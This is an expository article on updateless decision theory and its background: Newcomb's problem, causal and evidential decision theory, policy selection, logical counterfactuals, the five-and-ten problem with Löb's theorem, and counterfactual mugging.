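# Updateless decision theory and UDT 1.1: choosing policies, self-reference and trust in later decisions

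## The decision problems that UDT was built for

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice proposed in 2009 by the computer engineer Wei Dai on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. An agent that follows UDT picks the response it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, and keeps to that response even when a later observation makes it look like a bad choice. Dai revised the theory in 2010 as UDT 1.1. Both versions grew out of puzzles in which someone predicts or copies the agent. In these puzzles, the standard theories of choice tend to leave the agent with less than it could have had, or wishing it had committed itself earlier.

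### Expected utility, updating and policies

Most decision theories start from expected utility. A utility u is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's lights. The expected utility of an action a is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × u(a, s), summed over the states s that the world might be in.

The words "if a" matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who argues that he may as well not study, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He forgets that studying changes his chance of passing.

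Suppose the student assigns a utility of 100 to passing and −20 to the effort of studying. His prior, p, gives a probability of 0.5 to the exam being hard and 0.5 to it being easy. If he studies, he passes a hard exam with probability 0.8 and an easy one for certain. If he does not study, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. Under p, his expected utility is 70 if he studies and 55 if he does not.

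Now a friend tells him "hard" or "easy", and the friend is right nine times in ten. The tip is an observation, o. When the student hears "easy", he updates by replacing the prior with the posterior, the probabilities conditional on what he has heard. The posterior chance of a hard exam is 10%. Studying has an expected value of 78 and not studying has 83, so he doesn't study. If he had heard "hard", the expected values would have been 62 and 27, and he would have studied.

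He could also have chosen a policy before the friend spoke. A policy, π, maps every possible observation to an action, so with two tips and two actions he has four policies to choose from. The two tips are equally likely under the prior, so studying on "hard" and resting on "easy" is worth the average of 62 and 83, or 72.5. Always studying is worth 70, never studying 55, and doing the opposite of what the tip suggests 52.5.

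The best policy therefore consists of exactly the actions the student would have chosen by updating first and then deciding. As Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, conditioning on one's observations is usually the best policy. But in this example, neither the exam nor the friend's tip depended on what the student would do on hearing the tip. UDT was designed for cases without that kind of independence.

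### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known such case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone. She has since left, and nothing can now change what B contains. (On LessWrong the predictor in such stories is usually Omega, an imagined being both reliable and honest.)

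| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Decision theorists agree on the table but disagree about what "P(s if a)" means. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it is the ordinary conditional probability of state s given that the agent did a. In causal decision theory (CDT), it reflects only what the action would bring about. The two readings can differ because one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

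For an EDT agent, taking one box is strong evidence of a full box. With money standing in for utility, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, also have it, the sums are:

- B only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent takes one box. With these payoffs, it would do the same for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

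A CDT agent instead reasons that nothing it does now can change q, the probability that B is full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the agent two-boxes. A competent predictor foresees this reasoning and leaves B empty, and CDT agents average $11,000.

This doesn't persuade most causal decision theorists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually answer that the problem rewards irrationality, since the one-boxer who finds a million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what an agent will decide, not to how it decides, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

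It would be natural to conclude that EDT is simply the better theory, but it has an embarrassment of its own. Imagine a world in which smoking is harmless, and in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because lighting up would be bad news about the lesion. The abstinence prevents nothing. (Some defenders of EDT argue that an agent who knows its own motives well enough would smoke after all, but the same argument has it taking both boxes.)

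Many people want to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the lesion case. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, tried Newcomb's problem and a close relative of the lesion case on four friends who were new to both. Three took one box, and all three ended up giving the causal answer in the other problem. Four people are too few to prove much, but their answers illustrate the combination that a new theory would have to account for.

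The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has argued that none of the proposed real-life examples of Newcomb problems qualifies. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with a detailed account of how a predictor could reach significant accuracy, and argues that people could plausibly face such a choice. The doubt seems weaker for an agent that is a computer program. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) that anyone who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

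### A world that contains the agent's own reasoning

CDT treats the contents of box B like any other fact about the room. But the obvious explanation for the predictor's accuracy is that it uses a model of the agent, which goes through much the same considerations and reaches the same answer. If so, the agent's current reasoning has, in effect, already happened once inside the predictor.

Soares and Fallenstein give a plainer example, in which two identical deterministic agents play a prisoner's dilemma once, each knowing that the other is identical. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability q to the other's cooperating. It values cooperation at 2q and defection at 2q + 1, so it defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

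But two of the four outcomes in that calculation cannot occur. Identical deterministic programs given identical inputs return identical outputs, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. The agent is therefore choosing between 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Cooperating is also better against an imperfect copy. If the opponent makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time, cooperating brings 1.8 on average and defecting brings 1.2.

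The two players are linked even though neither causally affects the other. Yudkowsky's post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the analogy of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display immediately knows what the other one shows, before light could have travelled between them, because both displays depend on the same product. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), CDT misses such links because a CDT agent's causal model of its situation leaves out the function by which the agent itself decides.

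This also distinguishes the predictor in Newcomb's problem from the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion contains no model of the smoker's deliberation, so it doesn't depend on what the smoker decides. An agent that tracked where its own reasoning occurs in the world could take one box and still smoke.

However, to weigh defection, the agent has to ask what would follow if its procedure returned "defect". If the procedure in fact returns "cooperate", that supposition is logically impossible, like supposing that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they consider this the main drawback of their theory compared with CDT.

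### The wish to have committed earlier

Suppose a CDT agent hears about Newcomb's problem a day before the predictor examines it, and can sign a contract that will force it to take only box B. Signing would cause the predictor to expect one box and fill B, so the agent values signing at $990,000. It knows that if it stays free it will take both boxes, which is worth $11,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract. Once the predictor has gone, the same agent with the same preferences would rather be free to take both boxes.

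A causal theorist can deny that this is incoherent, because signing early influences the predictor and choosing late does not. On this defence, which Yudkowsky states fairly, the agent is judging two different acts and has not reversed its preference. He answers that the predictor foresees spontaneous one-boxers as easily as bound ones, so an agent that takes one box gets the same money whether it resolved to do so yesterday or decides on the spot, and it should not have to pay for the contract. This will persuade only those who already think that a decision should be judged by its outcomes and not by the causal route to them.

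Oesterheld and Conitzer found a case harder to dismiss, because the agent in it voluntarily makes a purchase that loses money on average. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, she put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not take, and she is right with probability 0.75. Any box he buys therefore contains $0.75 on average, 25 cents less than he paid.

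A CDT buyer still buys a box. He reasons that the money is already in place and that, since he can take at most one box, at least one of the two must have a 50% or better chance of holding $3. Buying that box has an expected gain of at least 50 cents. Suppose the prediction is made on Sunday, the sale is on Tuesday, and on Monday the seller offers to call it off for 20 cents. The buyer foresees that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, even though he could keep all his money by refusing both offers.

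The Newcomb agent learns nothing about box B before it chooses, so none of this yet shows that updating is to blame. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a variant in which both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take B alone on seeing the million there. EDT also goes wrong here. Once an EDT agent has seen the million and updated on it, one box is worth $1,000,000 and two are worth $1,001,000, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this, so B is almost always empty. Before looking, the agent would gladly have bound itself to leave the $1,000 behind, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would even pay for a blindfold. It has no such regret in the opaque version, and the only difference is that here it has seen what is in B and conditioned on it.

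Soares and Fallenstein show that the ability to rewrite its own code solves only some of a CDT agent's problems. If the agent is about to be copied and then play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it won't, because the change can no longer causally affect the copy. CDT agents therefore protect themselves against future predictions and copies, but not against those already made.

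### How UDT arose

In the summer of 2009, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that he had a "timeless decision theory" that handled Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma without needing commitments. He had not written it up, and said that doing so would take a long series of posts. His post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, listed problems the theory could not yet solve, including counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which the agent seems to need to decide "as if" it had not seen how a coin landed. Commenters urged him to publish what he had.

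On 13 August Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, in which he explained that he had little hope of seeing Yudkowsky's theory soon, so he had tried to combine ideas from the forum with a few of his own. The name "updateless" came later. Within a week Yudkowsky replied with a summary of his theory, and allowed that Dai and another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, might have solved one of his open problems. UDT combines two ideas: choosing whole policies, and treating oneself as choosing the output of one's algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein trace the first to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994, and credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with discovering the second independently.

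Dai's post also describes UDT as self-referential, in the sense that the agent's description of the world includes the decision procedure it is using to think about that world. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, S, and to think of the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. To work out how the universe will go, the agent must know what S returns, which is what it is trying to decide. It cannot find the answer by running S, because the question is what S ought to be.

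This need not lead to paradox. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, for their own related theory, that an agent can have a symbol for its output without knowing the value, and that a theorem the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build programs that contain accurate descriptions of themselves. The agent can leave its output as an unknown and ask which value would make the world go best.

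## How UDT 1.0 computes a choice

In UDT 1.0, the agent looks for that value by trying every output it could give. Its source code S receives an input X, a bit string encoding all of the agent's memories and current sensory input, and must return another string, Y. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai uses brute-force search for simplicity and says that a real system should do something cleverer.

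### From programs to a formula

Whoever writes S has to give it a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, each of them one way the universe might be. These are the world-programs. A world-program takes no input from outside, and somewhere in its run it may call S. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, gives one for Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, which comes to this:

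```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == "B only" else 0
    if agent() == "B only":
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

The first call to the agent is the predictor's model of it, and the second is the agent standing in front of the boxes.

S also needs a utility function, which in Dai's design assigns a single number to a list of execution histories, one for each world-program. An execution history is the complete record of what a program does as it runs. If the agent's concerns about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, the function splits into an ordinary utility function for each program and a set of probabilities over the programs. The prior over worlds is therefore one way of representing what the agent cares about.

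The agent may have the full text of a world-program and still not know what it will do. The program may take far too long to run, and it contains S, whose output the agent is still trying to settle. Dai therefore assumes a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that takes each candidate Y and returns probabilities for the execution histories. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world-programs would have the histories E if the algorithm returned Y on input X. The expected utility of Y is then

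EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over the possible lists of histories E,

and the agent returns the Y with the highest total. McAllister believes that Dai generally lets the intuition read the source code of the world-programs, but the formalism doesn't require this. It only requires that the probabilities come from somewhere.

The choice of Y can affect programs that never call S. Dai gives the examples of a program that calls a different subroutine, S′, which always returns the same output as S, and a program that calls a subroutine returning only the first bit of S's output. A predictor who has written her own model of the agent is another such case.

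With o for the input, a for the output and π* for the agent's own policy, the algorithm becomes

π*(o) = argmax over a of E_p(u | π*(o) = a).

"Argmax over a" picks the action that makes the quantity after it largest, E_p is an average taken with the prior p, and the bar means "given that". An EDT agent would use E_p(u | o, π*(o) = a), which differs only in that it also conditions on o. In UDT 1.0, o determines which entry of the policy the agent is filling in, without changing any probabilities.

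Using the prior instead of updating usually makes no difference to the choice. In the exam example, suppose the student's friend says "easy". If the student updates, he compares 78 for studying with 83 for resting. By the prior, the friend says "easy" half the time, so studying on "easy" contributes 39 to his expected utility and resting contributes 41.5. Whatever he would do on hearing "hard" adds the same amount to both, so he rests whether or not he updates. As Dai remarks, worlds in which the agent never receives X, and which don't depend on its answer to X, have no effect on the comparison. The agent therefore doesn't need to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

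With transparent boxes they don't drop out. Whether box B is empty depends on what the agent would do on seeing it full, so the worlds with an empty box still count for an agent that is looking at the million. (The formula also settles one observation at a time, which can leave the agent's answers to different observations badly coordinated. Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, repairs this.)

### The urn

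Dai uses an example from Yudkowsky to show that UDT 1.0 can learn from experience even though it never updates. Balls are drawn one at a time, without replacement, from an urn that holds 5 red and 5 white balls. Before each draw the agent states a probability x that the ball will be red. It scores log₂ x if the ball is red and log₂(1 − x) if it is white, so the best possible score is zero and a confident mistake scores far below that. The world-program starts from a number that encodes one of the 10! = 3,628,800 orders in which the balls can be drawn, and before each draw it calls S with the colours drawn so far.

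Suppose the colours so far are red, red. An agent that updates would reason that 3 of the 8 remaining balls are red and answer 0.375. The UDT 1.0 agent keeps all 3,628,800 orders at their prior weight. But only 806,400 of them begin with two reds. In the other 2,822,400, nothing calls S with the input "red, red", so the answer to that input can't affect the score. Of the 806,400 orders that matter, 302,400 have a red ball third and 504,000 a white one. The agent therefore wants the x that maximises

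302,400 × log₂ x + 504,000 × log₂(1 − x),

which is 302,400 / 806,400 = 0.375.

Dai gives a sample run in which the balls come out red, red, white, white, red, red, red, white, white, white. The agent's predictions start at 0.5, 0.444 and 0.375 and end with three zeros, and its total score is −7.98. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored −10. Dai also suggests a cruder method: S generates random functions from histories to predictions and computes the average score each would earn. With enough tries, S is likely to find one close to the best.

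The agent's answers match Bayesian updating here because its answer to a given history affects the score only in runs where that history occurs. If someone in the other runs simulated how the agent would answer "red, red" and paid it accordingly, 0.375 might no longer be the best answer.

### What "if I output Y" can mean

In the urn example, the agent can easily work out what follows from each answer. In general, the mathematical intuition has to do this, and Dai did not say how. This is hard because S is a fixed program that returns only one output given X, and the world-program around it has only one possible run. *Controlling Constant Programs* contrasts a world-program, which has no variable that someone can set, with an ordinary control problem, where the outcome depends explicitly on such a variable.

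Asking about an output that S won't give therefore means supposing something logically impossible, as in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls such suppositions counterpossibles. Another common name is logical counterfactuals.

The agent can avoid the impossible supposition by replacing every call to S in the world-program with Y and running the result. In the Newcomb program above, "B only" gives $1,000,000 and "both" gives $1,000. The edited program really does produce these results, so there is no contradiction. However, the agent has to know where to make the edits, and the predictor's model may be in another programming language or too convoluted to recognise. Soares and Fallenstein consider a more general version, in which a graph represents both causal and logical connections, and the agent sets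 the single node for its algorithm to each policy in turn and traces the effects. They don't know how to construct such a graph from a description of the world in terms of molecules. The graph would also have to show how the algorithm affects things that aren't exact copies of it, such as an opponent that makes the agent's move 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise.

A logically uncertain agent could instead leave the world-program unchanged. It would assign probabilities to statements such as "S returns 'B only' on this input", much as a person might to a claim about the millionth digit of √2, and then condition on each possible output. This is the most literal reading of the formula for π*(o). If the agent believes that the predictor's model returns the same output as it does, conditioning on its own output changes what it expects the model to return, wherever the model is in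 the world.

But this doesn't work if the agent has worked out that it won't do A, because the probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A), which is then 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a standard Bayesian agent with its own source code will always have this problem. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and what the agent will do is one of those truths.

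If the agent has a little doubt about which action it will take, the fraction is well defined, but it can still give a bad answer. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is nearly certain that it will take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the better action, it is damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. The better action therefore looks worse to the agent, so it keeps taking the other one.

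Slepnev replaces the probabilities with proofs. His agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". It then takes the action with the highest u it found. In Newcomb's problem, the theorems it needs follow from the text of the world-program, so the agent doesn't need to examine how it works itself.

Slepnev argues that if the agent's axioms are sound, it will never prove that it won't take one of its available actions. In logic, "if A then B" is automatically true when A is false, so an agent that had such a proof could prove anything about the result of that action. Suppose it could derive a contradiction from "agent() = both". It could then also prove that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars, so it would take both boxes. Its axioms would therefore have proved something false, namely that it doesn't take both.

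Soares and Fallenstein give a version that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the outcome under consideration. The agent does not need to know where it is in the world, because a proof about the consequences of its policy already accounts for all its copies. But the method requires such a proof, which is a demanding requirement in a world with any randomness.

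Being good at proofs can also be a disadvantage. In a game from Slepnev, a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

### The five-and-ten problem

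Proof search can fail even in a problem with only one agent. An agent that cares only about money must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The proof that it can end up with the $5 uses Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955.

The theorem concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to express claims about programs and about PA's own proofs. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is that, for any sentence P, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. In symbols:

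□(□P → P) → □P

One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every sentence, since this only expresses confidence that PA's proofs can be relied on. In fact it does so only for sentences that it proves anyway. (This also makes it hard for an agent to trust successors that reason as it does.)

The theorem rests on three conditions, which *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists:

- If PA proves A, it proves □A.
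- PA proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B.
- PA proves that if A is provable, so is □A.

Using self-reference, we can construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → P. If PA proves L, then it also proves □L → P and □L, and therefore P. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □L → □P. Now suppose PA also proves □P → P. Then it proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so it proves L. It therefore proves □L, and hence P.

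Demski and Garrabrant apply this to the following agent, A, in a universe U that pays out whatever the agent takes:

```
def A():
    search for a long time for a proof of
      "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if there is a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

def U():
    return A()
```

It seems the agent should find nothing in favour of the $5 and take the $10 by default. But let P be the sentence "(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0)".

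1. Suppose that PA proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it returns 5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not return 10. The second half of P therefore has a false "if" clause, and is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This argument uses only the source code of A and U, and PA can reproduce it. PA therefore proves □P → P.
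5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

"If the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million" are both true because the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA hasn't proved anything false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since the agent only finds the proof if it searches for long enough.

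*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent hard-coded to look for one particular statement is no longer looking for ways to maximise its utility. The objection has some merit. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of that statement and otherwise takes the $10 by default. An agent that looked for any proof about which bill was better, trying short proofs first, would take the $10 in this universe, because the genuine proof that the $10 is better is very short.

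It might not do so in a slightly different universe. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) supposes that the universe does a long, complicated computation before it pays out the $10. The honest proof has to include the steps of that computation, which makes it longer. The spurious proof doesn't need them, so the agent may find it first. In his main example, a separate program hands the agent a proof, and the agent acts on it only after checking that it is valid. The agent still ends up with 5 instead of 10.

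So a mathematical intuition can be perfectly accurate and still lead the agent to a bad choice. A commenter on Slepnev's earlier post shows that this also holds when the intuition assigns probabilities. Imagine a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and an intuition that is 99% sure of both "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent didn't take action 1, so scoring the intuition for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

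*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the problem to the agent's knowledge of its own search order. To get from "there is a proof that the $10 yields $0" to "I will act on that proof", the agent has to know that it won't find a different proof about the $10 first. Benson-Tilsen works out exactly what agents will do if they test possible payoffs for each action in a known order. In the five-and-ten problem, such an agent takes the $5 if the first payoff it tests for the $10 is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

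### Attempts at repair

The best-known repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev (2011) presents it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and credits the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action, and if so, it takes that action at once. Otherwise, it looks for a provable payoff for each action and chooses the action with the highest one.

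In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves that taking the $10 yields $10, because that follows from the code of the universe. If PA also proved that taking the $10 yields $0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, it doesn't prove that taking the $10 yields $0, and the agent takes the $10.

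This agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and hence whether any given sentence has a proof, which no computer can do. Slepnev's 2010 agent avoided this by limiting the length of its proofs, but he came to dislike the limit because it was an arbitrary constant. The oracle agent also needs a provable payoff for every action. Slepnev says in the comments that he has no good solution for even slightly "unfair" problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma in which the players have different payoffs.

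Benson-Tilsen is ambivalent about the rule. He proves that, for his agents, the only search order guaranteed to find the best action starts with the highest possible payoff for every action, and he regards this as a form of playing chicken. (Soares and Fallenstein's version, which starts from the best outcome, has much the same protection when it evaluates itself.) But Benson-Tilsen finds it unappealing for an agent to cripple its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. An agent could immediately take any action to which it assigned probability 0, but in one framework this might only guarantee each action an infinitesimal probability.

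The rule can also cause mistakes. Suppose option 2 always pays $2, and option 1 pays $3 unless PA proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it pays $1. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove this, so option 1 looks like the better choice. But the agent reasons within PA to work out what would happen if it took option 1, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. If the agent won't in fact take an action, the only way PA leaves open for the agent to take it is that PA has proved it won't, which triggers the rule. The agent therefore concludes that option 1 would pay $1, and takes option 2.

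Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent's uncertainty about whether its hardware works doesn't remove the problem, as some people have hoped, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. They take more seriously the idea of having the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns the consequences from experience. This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to experiment. An action taken unpredictably may also have different consequences from the same action taken routinely. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The agent might benefit from a random, one-off theft, because the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and may see no point in punishing it, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a settled disposition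 to steal.

Copies of the agent raise a similar difficulty. If two copies in a prisoner's dilemma experiment by defecting at random, independently of each other, each will find that its defections don't affect the other's move, just as a causal decision theorist would conclude. In the comments on his 2011 post, Slepnev makes the related point that the copies would need correlated randomness, which he doesn't find realistic.

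Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the mistake to comparing different actions. An agent that only wants a payoff of at least 7 can take the first action that provably achieves it. It then relies only on a statement about the action it actually takes, so the statement's "if" clause is true. This agent gets the $10. But someone has to choose the threshold, and an agent that wants at least 5 could take either bill. The problem also returns if the agent has a fallback action and departs from it only for a provably better one, because it is comparing actions again. If the fallback is taking the $10, the agent may prove that if it takes the $10 it gets $1, and so take the $5 instead. The statement it proved is then true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

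Another approach keeps the agent's source code out of the axioms the agent reasons from. Step 1 above then fails, because the axioms no longer imply that the agent acts on the proof. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* observes that this brings back a "cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else. This is a serious drawback for UDT, which was supposed to describe an agent that is part of the world and can reason about its own copies.

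People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who knows she will take it may have a strange idea of what taking the $5 would mean (perhaps she would have to be blind), but she can still see that she would end up with less. Nobody has formalized this reasoning in a way that works for programs in general.

Soares and Fallenstein suspect that the question of what would have happened if a program had chosen differently may not always have an answer. They describe a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. An outsider who uses proof search to find this program's best policy can prove that it doesn't return "Med". Because a false premise implies anything, the outsider can then prove that returning "Med" would lead to the best outcome, and so may recommend it. That recommendation is clearly wrong, but it is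 less clear what would have happened if the program had "chosen" "High". They ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is also an agent.

### What Dai left open

Dai's original post listed the treatment of logical uncertainty as an open problem. The mathematical intuition and the expected-utility formula both stand in for a solution. The formula treats uncertainty about a mathematical fact just like uncertainty about a coin, and Dai asked readers to regard it as "a temporary placeholder". Later work on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, partly addresses the problem.

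He also left open how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Someone may want her friends to be happy, but the utility function in UDT 1.0 applies to execution histories, which are long records of computation. For every world-program on the list, something has to determine which parts of the record amount to a happy friend. If the translation is faithful, the output that is best for the programs should also be best according to her preferences; otherwise, the agent will optimise something else just as efficiently. A commenter on the post doubted that programmers could ever enter human preferences by hand, because people can act on their preferences but cannot state them in full.

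Dai suggested that a general decision theory should assume the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every mathematical structure exists physically. This assumption makes both problems as hard as possible. The agent would need preferences over all of mathematics, and would try to improve the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

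## What UDT recommends in the standard cases

The standard puzzles for comparing UDT with its rivals avoid both problems. Each puzzle specifies how the payoff depends on the agent's choice, so the agent barely needs the mathematical intuition, and money or some other score stands in for utility. The agent then only has to calculate E_p(u | π*(o) = a) for each action a and take the action with the highest value.

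### Transparent boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she expects that the agent would take only B if it saw the million there. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes.

A UDT agent also has to consider the worlds in which B is empty. There are two possible observations and two actions, so it has four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they are worth:

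| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

So the UDT agent takes only B when it sees the million, leaving the $1,000. UDT 1.0, which chooses an action for each observation separately, gives the same answer because taking only B when it is full adds at least $979,010 to the expected payoff, whatever the agent would do if B were empty. If the agent finds B empty, it takes both boxes, because the predictor did not consider what the agent would do in that case.

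*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) treats this problem as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying, but if she can predict that he won't pay, she leaves him in the desert.

The answer depends on exactly what the predictor predicts. Suppose she never errs, so B is full if the agent will take B alone and empty if it will take both. The agent can then infer her prediction by looking at the box. An agent that takes B alone when it is full and both when it is empty will confirm whichever prediction she makes, so she can choose to leave it with $1,000. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, a predictor can control an agent in this way by choosing what to tell it, but the agent chooses how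 it would respond to each prediction. If it would take B alone even after seeing that B is empty, the only accurate prediction is that it will take B alone, and it gets the million. An agent that did the opposite of whatever prediction it saw would make the set-up impossible.

In this variant, a UDT agent that can't count on the predictor's goodwill should be willing to leave with nothing if the box is empty, though it will never have to.

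### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The agent first hears of the game when Omega tells it that the coin has landed heads.

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced the problem with stakes of $100 and $10,000 and with the sides of the coin reversed. He also ruled out some easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it can't be paying for a reputation. Nesov stipulates that the coin fell the same way in practically all parallel worlds, so the agent isn't supposed to take comfort in worlds where it fell the other way. Someone who knew of the game beforehand could have signed a contract that made refusing more expensive than paying, but this agent learns of the game too late.

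A CDT agent refuses because handing over $10 only causes it to lose $10. An EDT agent has conditioned on heads, and nobody receives $100 in the remaining worlds, so it also refuses. The UDT agent uses the prior, under which paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 and refusing is worth $0, so it pays. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the same three verdicts and explains UDT's by saying that the decision influences both the heads and tails branches.

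The world-program that Dai wrote for this case in *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows how it does so. He kept Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000. With the smaller stakes, and slightly tidied, it is:

```
def world(coin):
    balance = 10
    if coin == "heads" and agent("heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 10
    if coin == "tails" and predict(agent, "heads") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 100
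    return balance
```

The program uses the agent's answer to "heads" in both branches. On tails, nobody asks the agent for anything, but its payoff still depends on what it would have said on heads. If the agent pays, it ends with $0 on heads and $110 on tails, an average of $55. If it refuses, it ends with $10 either way. The difference is again $45.

The agent has to examine the function `predict` and judge how closely the prediction follows the agent's real answer. Paying is worthwhile if it raises the probability that Omega predicts "pay" by more than 10 percentage points. A predictor that is equally good at recognising payers and refusers must therefore be more than 55% accurate. With Dai's stakes, the threshold is 50.5%.

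The prior probability of heads also matters. If the agent knew that the coin had a probability h of landing heads, a policy of paying would have an expected value of 100(1 − h) − 10h dollars. This is negative once h exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, so a UDT agent would then refuse to pay despite the chance of a reward.

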